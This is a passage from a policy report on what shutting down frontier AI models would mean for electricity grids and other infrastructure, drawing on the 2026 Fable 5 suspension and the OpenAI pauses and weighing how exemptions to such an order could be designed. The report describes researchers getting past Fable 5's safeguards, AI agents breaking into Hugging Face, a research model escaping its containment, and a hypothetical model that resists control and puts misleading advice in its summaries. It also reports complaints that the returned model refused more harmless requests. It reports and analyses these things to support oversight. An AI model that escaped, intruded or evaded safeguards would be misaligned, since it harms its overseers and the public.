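| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Data from the devices trains predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Predictive models look for early signs of faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and advise operators |
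| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents improve office processes |

According to the agencies, narrow machine learning is typical of layers 0 to 3, and language models are typical of layers 4 and 5. Genie doesn't fit this division exactly because it uses language models to advise grid staff, but it does so within an outage management application and has no reported control over equipment.

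On physical safety, CISA and ASD's ACSC say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can fabricate information and may be too unreliable for critical decisions. This does not rule out using a language model to advise an operator or make decisions unrelated to safety. Because the guidance is voluntary, it is better evidence of what nine agencies consider prudent than of what operators do.

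Its other advice would make a shutdown much easier to cope with. The agencies tell operators to ensure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, asking vendors whether a product can work on the premises without constant internet access, and signing contracts that let the operator disable AI features. An operator that had done all this could keep its equipment running even if it lost every hosted model.

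But the agencies also report that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. They expect increasingly sophisticated devices with AI that can help engineer and modify controls. Where AI is already updating the logic that governs equipment, they recommend safety thresholds and points at which a person can step in. They don't say how often AI updates this logic, or whether the AI is a language model.

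Ofgem concluded from a later session of its lab that AI is likely to work best when it complements established engineering processes rather than replacing them. Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks*, an independent review that the British government published on 8 September 2026, recommends deploying proven AI faster and setting clear governance as AI becomes more autonomous. The government had intended to respond in a strategy before the end of 2026, but *Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision* now promises it for 2027.

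### How widespread this is

Surveys are less precise than the individual cases. For *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, Yu (2026) drew on four roundtables, more than 40 interviews and about 80 responses to two British surveys. Yu found that companies already use AI to operate, maintain and plan the grid, but that this use is "partial rather than systemic" and many promising applications remain in trials. Yu says that more autonomous and decentralised ways of running a power system are neither mature nor common anywhere in the world.

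Yu's interim plan doesn't distinguish generative AI from older machine learning, so a demand forecaster and a chatbot could both count as AI in use. One of the two surveys went only to technology providers and research organisations, which may not know what utilities rely on every day. The results therefore can't be used to estimate what share of British networks would be affected if frontier models stopped.

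S&P Global (2026) describes adoption in much stronger terms. Its survey of staff at utilities and oil and gas companies, published on 31 March, found aggressive and wide-ranging use of AI, though with inconsistent short-term returns. The two findings are compatible because a company can use AI in many departments and still run its pumps or power lines without it. S&P Global also included an industry that Yu did not, and it surveyed IT and business staff, who would see AI in offices and customer service as well as in operations.

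### What holds language models back

In 2025, EPRI tested five leading language models on questions that grid professionals should be able to answer. E&E News' *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 came first and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro second, but both earned only a B-minus on the easiest questions, which were multiple choice. All five did badly on the hardest questions, which were open-ended. The American Public Power Association quotes EPRI as saying accuracy on open-ended questions could fall below 50% in some cases.

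Developers have since released much more capable models, so those scores are a weak guide to what a late-2026 model would get right. EPRI planned to follow the tests with pilots of AI assistants in utilities' operations, which should be more informative. It is also developing a language model trained on data from the power industry. If utilities came to prefer specialised models like that one, they could use more AI without depending more on frontier models.

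Response time is among the obstacles that would remain even if a model answered every question correctly. A hosted model that usually answered in two seconds but sometimes took ten could not keep up with the four-second cycle of automatic generation control, though a ten-second delay would be harmless in a document search. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that timing requirements vary greatly between sectors and matter most when AI takes an active part in control.

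Language models are also hard to certify. Engineers usually build some randomness into a model's output, so the same question can produce different answers. That makes it difficult to prove how the model will behave in every condition a safety system might face. The agencies warn that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for infrastructure, and that international technical standards for AI mostly address office computing.

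Operators also have good reasons to be cautious. Yu notes that the benefits of AI are often spread across the whole power system, while the individual company bears the costs and risks. If a company's AI causes a blackout, the company will take the blame, but much of any money the AI saves may go to others. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, a summary by Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative of a report with European and American industry groups, lists validation, secure deployment and regulators' confidence among the conditions for wider use. Even Trey Lauderdale, who runs Atomic Canyon, told The Markup that there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI to run his nuclear plant at that point.

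This caution has slowed adoption but not stopped it. Genie went from tests of individual agents to nightly use in about a year. Atomic Canyon went from one power plant to a product for the whole industry in less than two years, and it is now developing a troubleshooting assistant. Tamara Kneese of Data & Society, a research group, told The Markup that she doubted a nuclear plant would limit generative AI to one task. Atomic Canyon's plans suggest she was right, although troubleshooting advice is still far from operating a reactor.

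### Software and suppliers

A utility that uses no language models can still depend on them through its suppliers. At the panel Khuhro describes, the California grid operator distinguished AI that helps people build applications from AI that drives a workflow. An application that AI only helped to build can run without the AI. Suppose a programmer at a supplier asks a frontier model to write code that opens a relief valve when pressure in a pipe exceeds 8 bar, then tests the code and installs it on a controller. The controller follows fixed instructions and never contacts the model, so shutting down the model doesn't affect the valve.

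The effect comes later, when the code needs repair. Suppose customers report 40 faults a month, and the supplier's engineers can fix all 40 with a frontier model but only 25 without it. The backlog would be 15 faults after one month of a shutdown and 45 after three. Most might be trivial. But if the government had ordered the shutdown because of a cyberattack, the supplier would be slower to fix security flaws while attackers were looking for them.

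The engineers could work through the code themselves, but that would take longer if a model had written most of it and nobody on the staff knew it well. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Their warning is about operators, but programmers could lose skills in the same way. A supplier could reduce the problem by using a local model, which would keep working if the hosted services closed. Choi's presentation includes coding with local AI.

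Outsiders can't easily tell how much control software is written with language models, because finished code carries no reliable sign of who or what wrote it. The researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory consider these models strong at coding, and suppliers of industrial software have the same reasons as other companies to use them, so some dependence is likely, though its extent is unclear.

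By contrast, products that send requests to a hosted model while they run lose the functions that depend on it as soon as the model stops. A utility may not know that it owns such a product. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says that larger companies don't always know when a vendor has turned on AI functions. For example, a supplier could add a hosted assistant to its maintenance software in a routine update. If technicians then relied on the assistant instead of the old fault codes, they would struggle when it stopped working.

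Bhargava reports that some companies are asking vendors for contract terms that would let them stop a product's AI if it went wrong. A utility also needs to know what will still work if someone else stops the AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask for a list of a product's software components and to find out where any AI models are hosted. A utility could then work out in advance which functions it would lose if a particular developer shut down.

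Suppliers' support services could fail at an intermediate speed. If a manufacturer's help desk relied on a frontier model to search its manuals, it would answer calls more slowly from the first hour of a shutdown. The utility's equipment would be unaffected, but if it broke down, the repair might take longer.

### What a frontier-only shutdown would affect now

The table shows how an order to shut down the leading developers' hosted models would affect each named system, assuming companies may keep using their own copies of other models.

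| Level of use | System | First day | After several months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching documents | Neutron Enterprise | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| Advising operators | Genie | Probably keeps working | Probably keeps working |
| Drafting plans | NESO's scheduling adviser | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Working in business systems | HyperQ | Stops if it uses Gemini | Some new power stations could connect late |
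| Setting equipment | No language model among the named systems | Equipment keeps running | Suppliers may be slower to repair software |

On this evidence, the shutdown order would already delay work in business systems. Utilities that use hosted assistants to search documents or advise staff would lose them immediately, but people could take over if the utilities had kept enough skilled staff. There is no sign yet that the electricity supply would fail on the first day because a frontier model had stopped adjusting equipment. That conclusion is firmer for the power companies discussed here than for infrastructure as a whole.

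If the government widened the order to cover all language models, Genie would stop too, and the California operator's reviewers would lose its nightly analysis of more than 500 requests. If the order covered all machine learning, it would also switch off the forecasters and fault detectors that are much closer to the equipment.

Open-weight models make it less clear what a frontier-only order covers. A supplier might take weights published by a frontier developer, train them further on grid data and install the result in its own data centre. An order covering only the developer's own services would leave that system running. One covering everything derived from the developer's models could stop it, and officials would probably have to ask the supplier which model it had started from.

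## What happened when frontier models were switched off in 2026?

The closest thing yet to a frontier-only shutdown began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. OpenAI's pauses in August and September stopped certain kinds of work, so they are a different kind of evidence.

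### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations powerful models for cyberdefence. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

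The order arrived at 5.21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic would need a licence to export either model or transfer it to a foreign national inside the United States, and would face "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it failed to comply. It had roughly 90 minutes to do so, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

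Anthropic says it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that cutting off everyone may also have served a political purpose, though the deadline and penalties would be enough to explain it.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Anthropic's other models |
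|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Glasswing partners | Available |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Available |
| 26–30 June | No customers | About 100 approved US organisations | Available |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding more | Available |

The order cut off customers' access to Fable 5, but Anthropic probably kept running the model on its own machines. During the suspension, the company trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests, and found that it stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It could hardly have done this without running Fable 5. If the danger had been a model escaping its developer's control, the order would have left the model running where an escape was most likely to start.

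The order may not have removed the ability that worried the government either. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, an attacker could have carried on with models that the order didn't mention, including Kimi, which comes from a Chinese developer. To remove an ability, a government has to find every model that has it, which takes longer than naming the one model that prompted the latest complaint.

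### A shutdown under export law

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used this power before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the order as an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from all countries.

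It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users only send prompts and get answers, and never see the weights or source code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

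The department's best reply is probably that a foreign company could distil its own model from Fable 5's answers. Harvard Law Review disputes this because the rules on releases inside the United States already exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

On 18 June, members of Congress asked the department to identify its legal authorities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued five days later. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the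 decision and that the law did not require them to.

Export law would be a poor basis for a general shutdown power. It might not stop a model from running in an American data centre if no foreigner had access to it. It wouldn't cover New England's demand forecaster, but only because the grid operator doesn't supply it to anybody abroad. If an American vendor sold weather forecasts to a Canadian grid, the department might try to use the same argument about access against the vendor's model, but it would still have to show that the technology was essential to national security.

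### What customers lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) says the model disappeared at once from services including Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. It also says that running sessions failed while new requests went to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 Went Offline in 72 Hours* says developers had no grace period and no workaround in the interface their programs used. Both accounts may be right, because some products choose a substitute model automatically while others request a model by name and fail if it is missing.

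Customers had an unusually good fallback in Opus 4.8. Fable 5 already passed flagged requests to it, so Anthropic had built the connection before the order came. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* (2026) confirms that Opus 4.8 was unaffected. An order against frontier models as a class would probably have stopped Opus 4.8 and the best models from OpenAI and Google, leaving customers to use much weaker models or do the work themselves.

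The research company Gartner judged that the immediate effect on organisations was limited, because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* still advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic substitute. It advised them to pause any work that couldn't tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour, and to decide which jobs should go back to people. At a utility, for example, an older model might be good enough to summarise a manual. But if it missed conflicts between planned outages that the newer model would have caught, it would be better for engineers to check the outage requests themselves.

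Fable 5 also came back slightly changed. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. A utility that had tested an assistant before a shutdown might therefore have to retest it afterwards, even if the model was nominally the same.

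A model that staff had used for months would be harder to withdraw. The dispute between Anthropic and the Defence Department is a poor guide to how long that would take, because courts reached different decisions about it. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation usually reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). An appeals court declined to suspend the label in April, but a federal judge paused it with a preliminary injunction. By late June, Reddie reports, the Commerce Department was letting government agencies use Mythos 5.

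### Infrastructure during the June withdrawal

Anthropic's statements and the reports by Freifeld and Shepardson and by Gartner do not mention any demand forecaster, controller or other narrow infrastructure system stopping in June. Such a stoppage is unlikely, because a forecaster on a grid operator's own server does not send requests to Fable 5, and a cautious utility would probably not have built a three-day-old model into its operations.

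The lack of reports is still weak evidence. A utility has little reason to announce that an internal tool stopped working, and people outside a supplier might not connect a late repair with the loss of its coding assistant.

The reported harm was to cyberdefence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says losing the models "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

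Axios gives no examples, and the loss may have been smaller than that wording suggests. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, for selected companies, and it said the order affected none of its other models. A partner with access to the earlier version lost only an upgrade it had used for at most three days.

The government made its first exception for infrastructure on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", in Anthropic's words. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100. They used Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity, such as finding software flaws before attackers do. Defenders can therefore have a case for using a frontier model during an emergency even if the model controls no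 equipment, and the one they want may be the one the government considers most dangerous.

The June letter also avoided the problem of checking each user's nationality by listing approved organisations and letting their foreign employees use the model too. This was practical for Mythos 5 because Anthropic already knew its few customers, but it would have been much harder for Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, so an approved utility could not count on keeping its access. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI had itself limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

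Accidental outages add little to this evidence. Google's record of its brief Gemini fault in February lists only Google's own products. The London power failure in October also took down ordinary cloud computing, so neither case shows how losing only the frontier models would have affected an essential service.

### Stopping an activity instead of a model

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for jobs in which they could execute code. It also paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some for its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company used the time to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring.

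Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and products for customers during the pause. After the two weeks, OpenAI held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It restarted the large frontier run on 28 August but was still holding back some small experimental runs.

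OpenAI's new monitoring rules cover reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Tools are programs that a model can operate, such as a web browser or a system for running code. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, then extended the rules to everything Astra did with tools.

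New England's demand forecaster falls outside both parts of this rule because it is far less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and cannot operate other programs. If a government banned tool use by models like Astra, an outage assistant built on one could still explain a procedure that an engineer pasted into it. But it couldn't look up the day's outage requests or file a new one, which is much of the reason for having it.

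The restriction suits an attack like July's, because the agents did damage by running code and reaching other companies' computers. It would do less to stop a model from helping someone plan an attack through conversation alone. An outside official would also find it hard to enforce. Anyone can see whether a public service is online, but only the developer's records show whether a model that is still answering questions is also running programs.

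OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, covering tool use by its most capable models as well as training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering around a restricted training environment and got out. By 19 November, OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

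The August pause mainly affected the developer. OpenAI reported great expense and delays to its research, and Fortune reported that the new controls would add about 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. Customers who used finished models did not have to replace them, so the pause provides little evidence of how infrastructure would cope without those models. The available accounts of the two pauses describe no effect on narrow infrastructure systems, and nothing in the August restrictions would have caused such systems to stop.

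Anthropic announced a similar stop on 30 November. Wright (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that the company has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment work. Anthropic says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, which it may extend in January. Control room operators would notice no difference, because the company's existing models, including the recent Fable 5.2, are still running.

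## Which exemptions would a workable order need, and how could they fail?

In June 2026 the US government stopped Claude Mythos 5 and decided two weeks later which organisations could regain access. A government could make that decision beforehand by writing exemptions into its order to let named systems or classes of systems keep running. How many exemptions it needs depends on how the order describes what must stop.

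### Three ways to write an order

An order that names the models to stop needs no exemptions, because everything else keeps running. It can also take effect quickly. In June, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with such an order. But officials must already know which model is dangerous and who runs it, and July's attack on Hugging Face was over before anyone knew this. Officials may also name too few models, as they seem to have done in June.

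Alternatively, an order can stop a class of models, such as every model on an official list of the most capable, and exempt particular uses. Officials then don't have to know which model is responsible, but they need to prepare the list and the exemptions in advance. Otherwise, operators will be applying for exemptions while their systems are down.

The threshold that defines which models an order covers also acts as an exemption. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that thresholds often exempt some companies from burdensome rules. An order could lower its threshold to catch small dangerous models, but *Small models, big threats* (2026) concluded that a computing limit low enough to block several harmful campaigns would also disrupt much ordinary work. The paper compared the computing power needed for those campaigns with that needed for tasks such as predicting protein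 structures, recognising objects for self-driving cars and detecting spam. Adding a dangerous small model to the list by name would do less harm than lowering the threshold.

Finally, an order can stop all AI and restore it by priority. This takes the least knowledge of the threat but the most knowledge of infrastructure, because officials have to know what each service depends on and decide what to restart first. Closing a data centre under the British amendment NC12 would stop all AI at one site, but without an order of priority for restoring it. The UK Parliament text requires incident reports and measures to prevent a recurrence before the centre can reopen. A weather model hosted there might have to stay offline until those requirements were met, even after a false alarm.

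| Form of order | What officials must know beforehand | Speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the models | Which model is dangerous and who runs it | Minutes to hours, once they know | Misses a dangerous system |
| Stop a class, with exemptions | Which models belong to it and which uses must continue | Hours with lists ready, days without | Stops a needed system that nobody thought to exempt |
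| Stop everything, restore by priority | What to restart first and what it depends on | Quick to issue, days to restore | Stops many needed systems |

### The grounding of September 11, 2001

The United States has once stopped an entire system and restored it by priority, when it grounded aircraft on 11 September 2001. AIN (2007), an aviation news service, reports that the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted all departures at 9.26 that morning, and that controllers told every aircraft in the air to land at 9.45. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021) reports that more than 4,500 aircraft were flying and that the sky was clear of commercial and private flights by 12.16.

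The government had a Cold War plan for this, called SCATANA (Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids). *Command Cells Speed Airspace Reactivation* (Scott, 2002) explains that military commanders used the plan's priority codes to decide who could fly, without putting the whole plan into effect. For about three days, every flight except military, police, air ambulance and firefighting ones needed approval from one office, where 15 to 20 people answered the phones. Some of the requests were for needs that planners could easily have overlooked. The Treasury wanted 200 flights to distribute about $25 billion in cash, and oil companies needed helicopters to evacuate rigs before a hurricane.

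A similar office for AI could easily become a bottleneck. If 2,000 operators each asked to keep one system running, and each of 20 officials took half an hour per request, reviewing them all would take 50 hours without a break.

In 2006 the government replaced SCATANA with the *Plan for the Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT)* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2006), which ranks flights in eight priorities. Priority One covers the president and aircraft actively defending the continent. Priority Two includes flights protecting nuclear plants and dams, Priority Six includes air ambulances and local police, and Priority Eight covers anything not listed elsewhere. Commanders may not delay or divert flights in the top two priorities, while each flight in Priority Eight needs individual permission.

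Air ambulances rank low because the plan's purpose is air defence. They wouldn't necessarily be grounded, since commanders choose how far down the list to go. But their low rank suggests a risk in letting security officials write a list for AI alone, because they might rank a waterworks below their own analysts' software.

Two other features would suit an AI shutdown order well. The list ranks missions, so a helicopter's priority depends on whether it is carrying a patient, not on its model. The plan also treats some flights individually, including incoming international flights that have passed the point of no return. An AI agent halfway through switching a power line is in a similar position, and an order could let it finish the step or hand over to a person.

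### Where the comparison fails

Aircraft are large, visible on radar and fairly easy to count, though the count was uncertain in 2001. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001) gives figures of 4,300, 4,546 and 4,873, the last covering only aircraft flying under instrument rules. It also reports that officials admitted they would struggle to prevent visual flights from airports without control towers, of which there were more than 15,000.

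AI models are much harder to track than aircraft. A model can be copied in an afternoon, and a stolen copy can run for as long as its server has power, whereas an aircraft eventually runs out of fuel. From outside, that server may look like one running a company's accounts. Controllers could also reach most pilots by radio, but officials have no common channel to everyone who runs a model.

Most AI systems also have no stopping point as safe as landing. A parked aircraft needs no further control, but a pumping station still has to deliver water after its software stops. An aircraft flies one mission at a time, while a hosted model can help a hospital and an attacker at once. Officials can use a priority list to decide which of the two to keep serving, but not to decide whether it is safe to keep the model running at all.

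### Five systems under three rules

The table applies three rules to five systems, using the compute estimates given earlier. It treats the systems as American for the AI Kill Switch Act and as British for NC12. The last column uses the 10²⁴ FLOP limit from Scher and colleagues as the boundary for a shutdown, although they meant it only for new training.

| System | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 | 10²⁴ FLOP rule |
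|---|---|---|---|
| Local demand forecaster | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Cloud weather model | Not covered | Covered if learned | Not covered |
| Language-model assistant bought as a service | Depends on the model and its supplier | Covered if it runs in Britain | Covered if built on a frontier model |
| Open-weight agent on a utility's own server | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if the model is as large as gpt-oss-120B |
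| Large protein model | Not covered unless the Secretary adds it | Depends on who uses it | Too close to call |

For the forecaster, it is unclear whether a control centre would count as a data centre under NC12. Even if it did, the utility's lawyers could argue that a company does not make a system "available" to itself.

NC12 should exclude physics-based weather models, which only solve equations that people wrote. But the clause does not explicitly exempt them, and its definition covers any machine that can "infer how to" generate predictions.

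**Assistant.** The American bill would cover an assistant only if its underlying model met the cost and revenue tests, and the model behind California's Genie probably does not. Under NC12, whether an assistant is covered depends on where the data centre is. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reposts a BBC report, says that when British ministers rejected a kill switch in September, they thought blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere.

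**Open-weight agent.** Training gpt-oss-120B took about five times the 10²⁴ limit, but at $2 per chip-hour the computing would cost only about $7 million, far below the American threshold. Even with a costlier model, the utility would not be a covered entity. This gap may reflect what prompted the bill. In an August interview (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), Lieu blamed "advanced closed-weight models" for the recent hacks. NC12 probably misses the agent for the same reasons it misses the forecaster, but this matters more for the agent because a system that can run code is much closer to those that attacked Hugging Face.

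ESM3, a protein model, is so close to the 10²⁴ compute limit that uncertainty in the estimate could put it on either side. Its developer could also ask for a medical technology exemption. The American bill excludes it on cost, but the Secretary could add it because of its biological capabilities. NC12 could cover it if a data centre offered it to many people or to an essential service, perhaps a hospital, but not if only a drug company's researchers used it. Even then, NC12 requires the emergency to involve a compromised network, so using the model to design a toxin would not be enough.

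The three rules therefore need different exemptions. NC12 needs one for the weather model. The 10²⁴ rule may need one for the protein model, if officials judge it safe. Under its current definitions, the American bill needs none for narrow systems, but it would need one for any utility that can't do without its hosted assistant.

### How exemptions fail

Companies would have a strong reason to relabel their products as exempt. AIN reports that in 2001 some private operators gave fake callsigns to get around the flight restrictions, even though fighters were escorting unauthorised aircraft to the ground. ESCAT still lets the organisation behind a flight determine that flight's priority. An AI developer losing millions of dollars a day could similarly instruct its frontier model to discuss only electrical transformers and sell it as a grid tool, though anyone who removed the instructions would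 have the frontier model back.

A developer could describe a general model as a small specialised one to gain an exemption, and officials would struggle to detect this from existing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no independent way to verify that companies have disclosed the relevant training runs, or that they have not evaded a threshold by distilling a model or splitting its training. Officials might therefore not discover the false description until after the emergency.

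Even an exemption claimed honestly might protect the wrong system. Crop dusters returned to the air on 14 September 2001, but two days later the FAA grounded them again because of credible threats that somebody might use them to spread chemicals. Their work was legitimate, but the same equipment could be used in an attack. The problem is greater with frontier models. In June the government restored infrastructure operators' access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. That was defensible when the worry was foreign access. If the worry had been that the model was acting against its operators, the exemption would have kept it running inside the organisations where it could do the most damage.

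An exemption based on the type of user can fail in the same way. The U.S. House of Representatives bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use, and the Secretary's yearly updates can't remove that exemption. An order therefore could not cover a university running a frontier-scale model for research, however dangerous the model turned out to be.

Lists also go out of date. SCATANA was partly meant to switch off navigation beacons so that enemy aircraft and missiles could not use them, but as Scott points out, satellite navigation had made that part of the plan largely irrelevant by 2001. The government must review ESCAT at least every two years, which would be far too slow for AI. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in less than six months. An exemption that names a model version lapses when the supplier upgrades, while one that names only the product lets the supplier switch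 to a new, untested model without telling anyone.

Which exemptions are needed also depends on how long the shutdown lasts. Farmers could manage without crop dusters for a few days, but growers warned that an indefinite grounding would bring crop diseases and shortages within weeks. Similarly, a utility might not need its maintenance-planning model on the first day but might need it badly by the second month.

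### Registering systems in advance

Registering exempt systems in advance would deal with much of the relabelling problem. A useful entry would give the system's job, the exact model it uses, where it runs, its inputs and outputs, who can switch it off, and what would replace it. An engineer could check most of that in an afternoon. Officials could then refuse any exemption first claimed during the emergency, unless there was an urgent threat to life.

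The register should not have to list every small forecasting program. If an order covers only frontier models, narrow systems fall outside it and don't need to apply for an exemption. MIRI's researchers would likewise leave most narrow applications alone. Small utilities are the least likely to keep up with paperwork, and they should not have to shut down a harmless program because a form is missing.

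Several proposals would give officials early notice of the models themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* shows that Aguirre's plan, a plan by Miotti and the draft by Scher and colleagues all begin licensing or monitoring at a hundredth of the compute at which they ban training. A register built on those lower thresholds would include a model before it reached the dangerous range. But a compute threshold does not govern what happens to a model after training, as *Beyond Training* argues, so the register would also need to record where people use it.

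A register of every AI system that a country's power grid can't run without would be valuable to an attacker, so officials would have to protect it and limit who could read it. Self-reported entries can also be false. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes additional reporting by cloud companies as feasible, but nobody has tested how accurate their reports would be if someone were trying to cheat.

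### Exempting functions, for a limited time

An exemption for a function might let a model summarise outage requests for grid staff but not run code or contact other computers. The American bill would allow this, since the Secretary could order a developer to suspend a particular "use pattern" and leave others running. Similarly, when the United States and Canada grounded civil aircraft for 12 hours in 1961 to test their air defences, they allowed flights needed for health or safety, such as firefighting and emergency medical care.

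Whether this is safe depends on the source of the danger. If criminals are misusing a model, a utility can keep using it for summaries with little risk, because the criminals have lost their access. If the model itself is resisting control, even a narrow use keeps it running on a machine from which it might escape, and it could put misleading advice in its summaries. Officials should therefore not exempt any use of a model that they suspect of acting on its own. If they don't yet know which model is responsible, they should exempt none of the suspected models, and the utility has to rely on its fallback.

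Time limits reduce the harm from a mistaken exemption. If exemptions expire after 72 hours, a bad one lasts at most three days unless officials renew it without reviewing it. The draft agreement with the 10²⁴ limit has a similar safeguard: its director-general could change a threshold immediately for security reasons, but the change would lapse after thirty days without approval from the governing council. Short limits create work, though. Renewing 100 exemptions every three days at half an hour each would take 50 hours of staff time per round, which is manageable. Renewing 5,000 would take 2,500 hours, which is another reason to keep narrow systems outside the order altogether.

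An expiry date can also cause harm if it falls at a bad time. An exemption for a model that helps restore power after a storm should not lapse because nobody answered an email. The order could require officials to warn the operator a day ahead and confirm that its fallback works before ending the exemption.

### Tested fallbacks and earlier models

The best remedy is a fallback good enough to make the exemption unnecessary. An operator that asks to keep a frontier model running is admitting that it can't manage safely without one, so work on a fallback should begin with each request.

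Testing has to involve switching something off. ESCAT requires a test at least once a year, but the Code of Federal Regulations forbids grounding or diverting any aircraft during it, so the test shows only whether the message gets through. The exercises in NC12 would go further by testing whether a data centre can receive a shutdown direction and carry it out safely, but they would not show whether a water company could cope afterwards. To find out, the company would have to turn off its own assistant for a shift, have staff do the work, and record what they missed. It would also need to repeat the test in difficult conditions, because a method that works on a mild day may fail in a heatwave.

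Going back to an earlier model is more convenient than going back to paper. Customers had this option in June with Opus 4.8. It works well if the fault is new, such as a gap in the latest version's safeguards, but not if both versions share the cause. If a developer trained both models on the same corrupted data, or rewarded both for the same deceptive behaviour, the earlier one would be suspect too. An order against a whole class of models might also cover the earlier version, so officials would have to exempt it by name.

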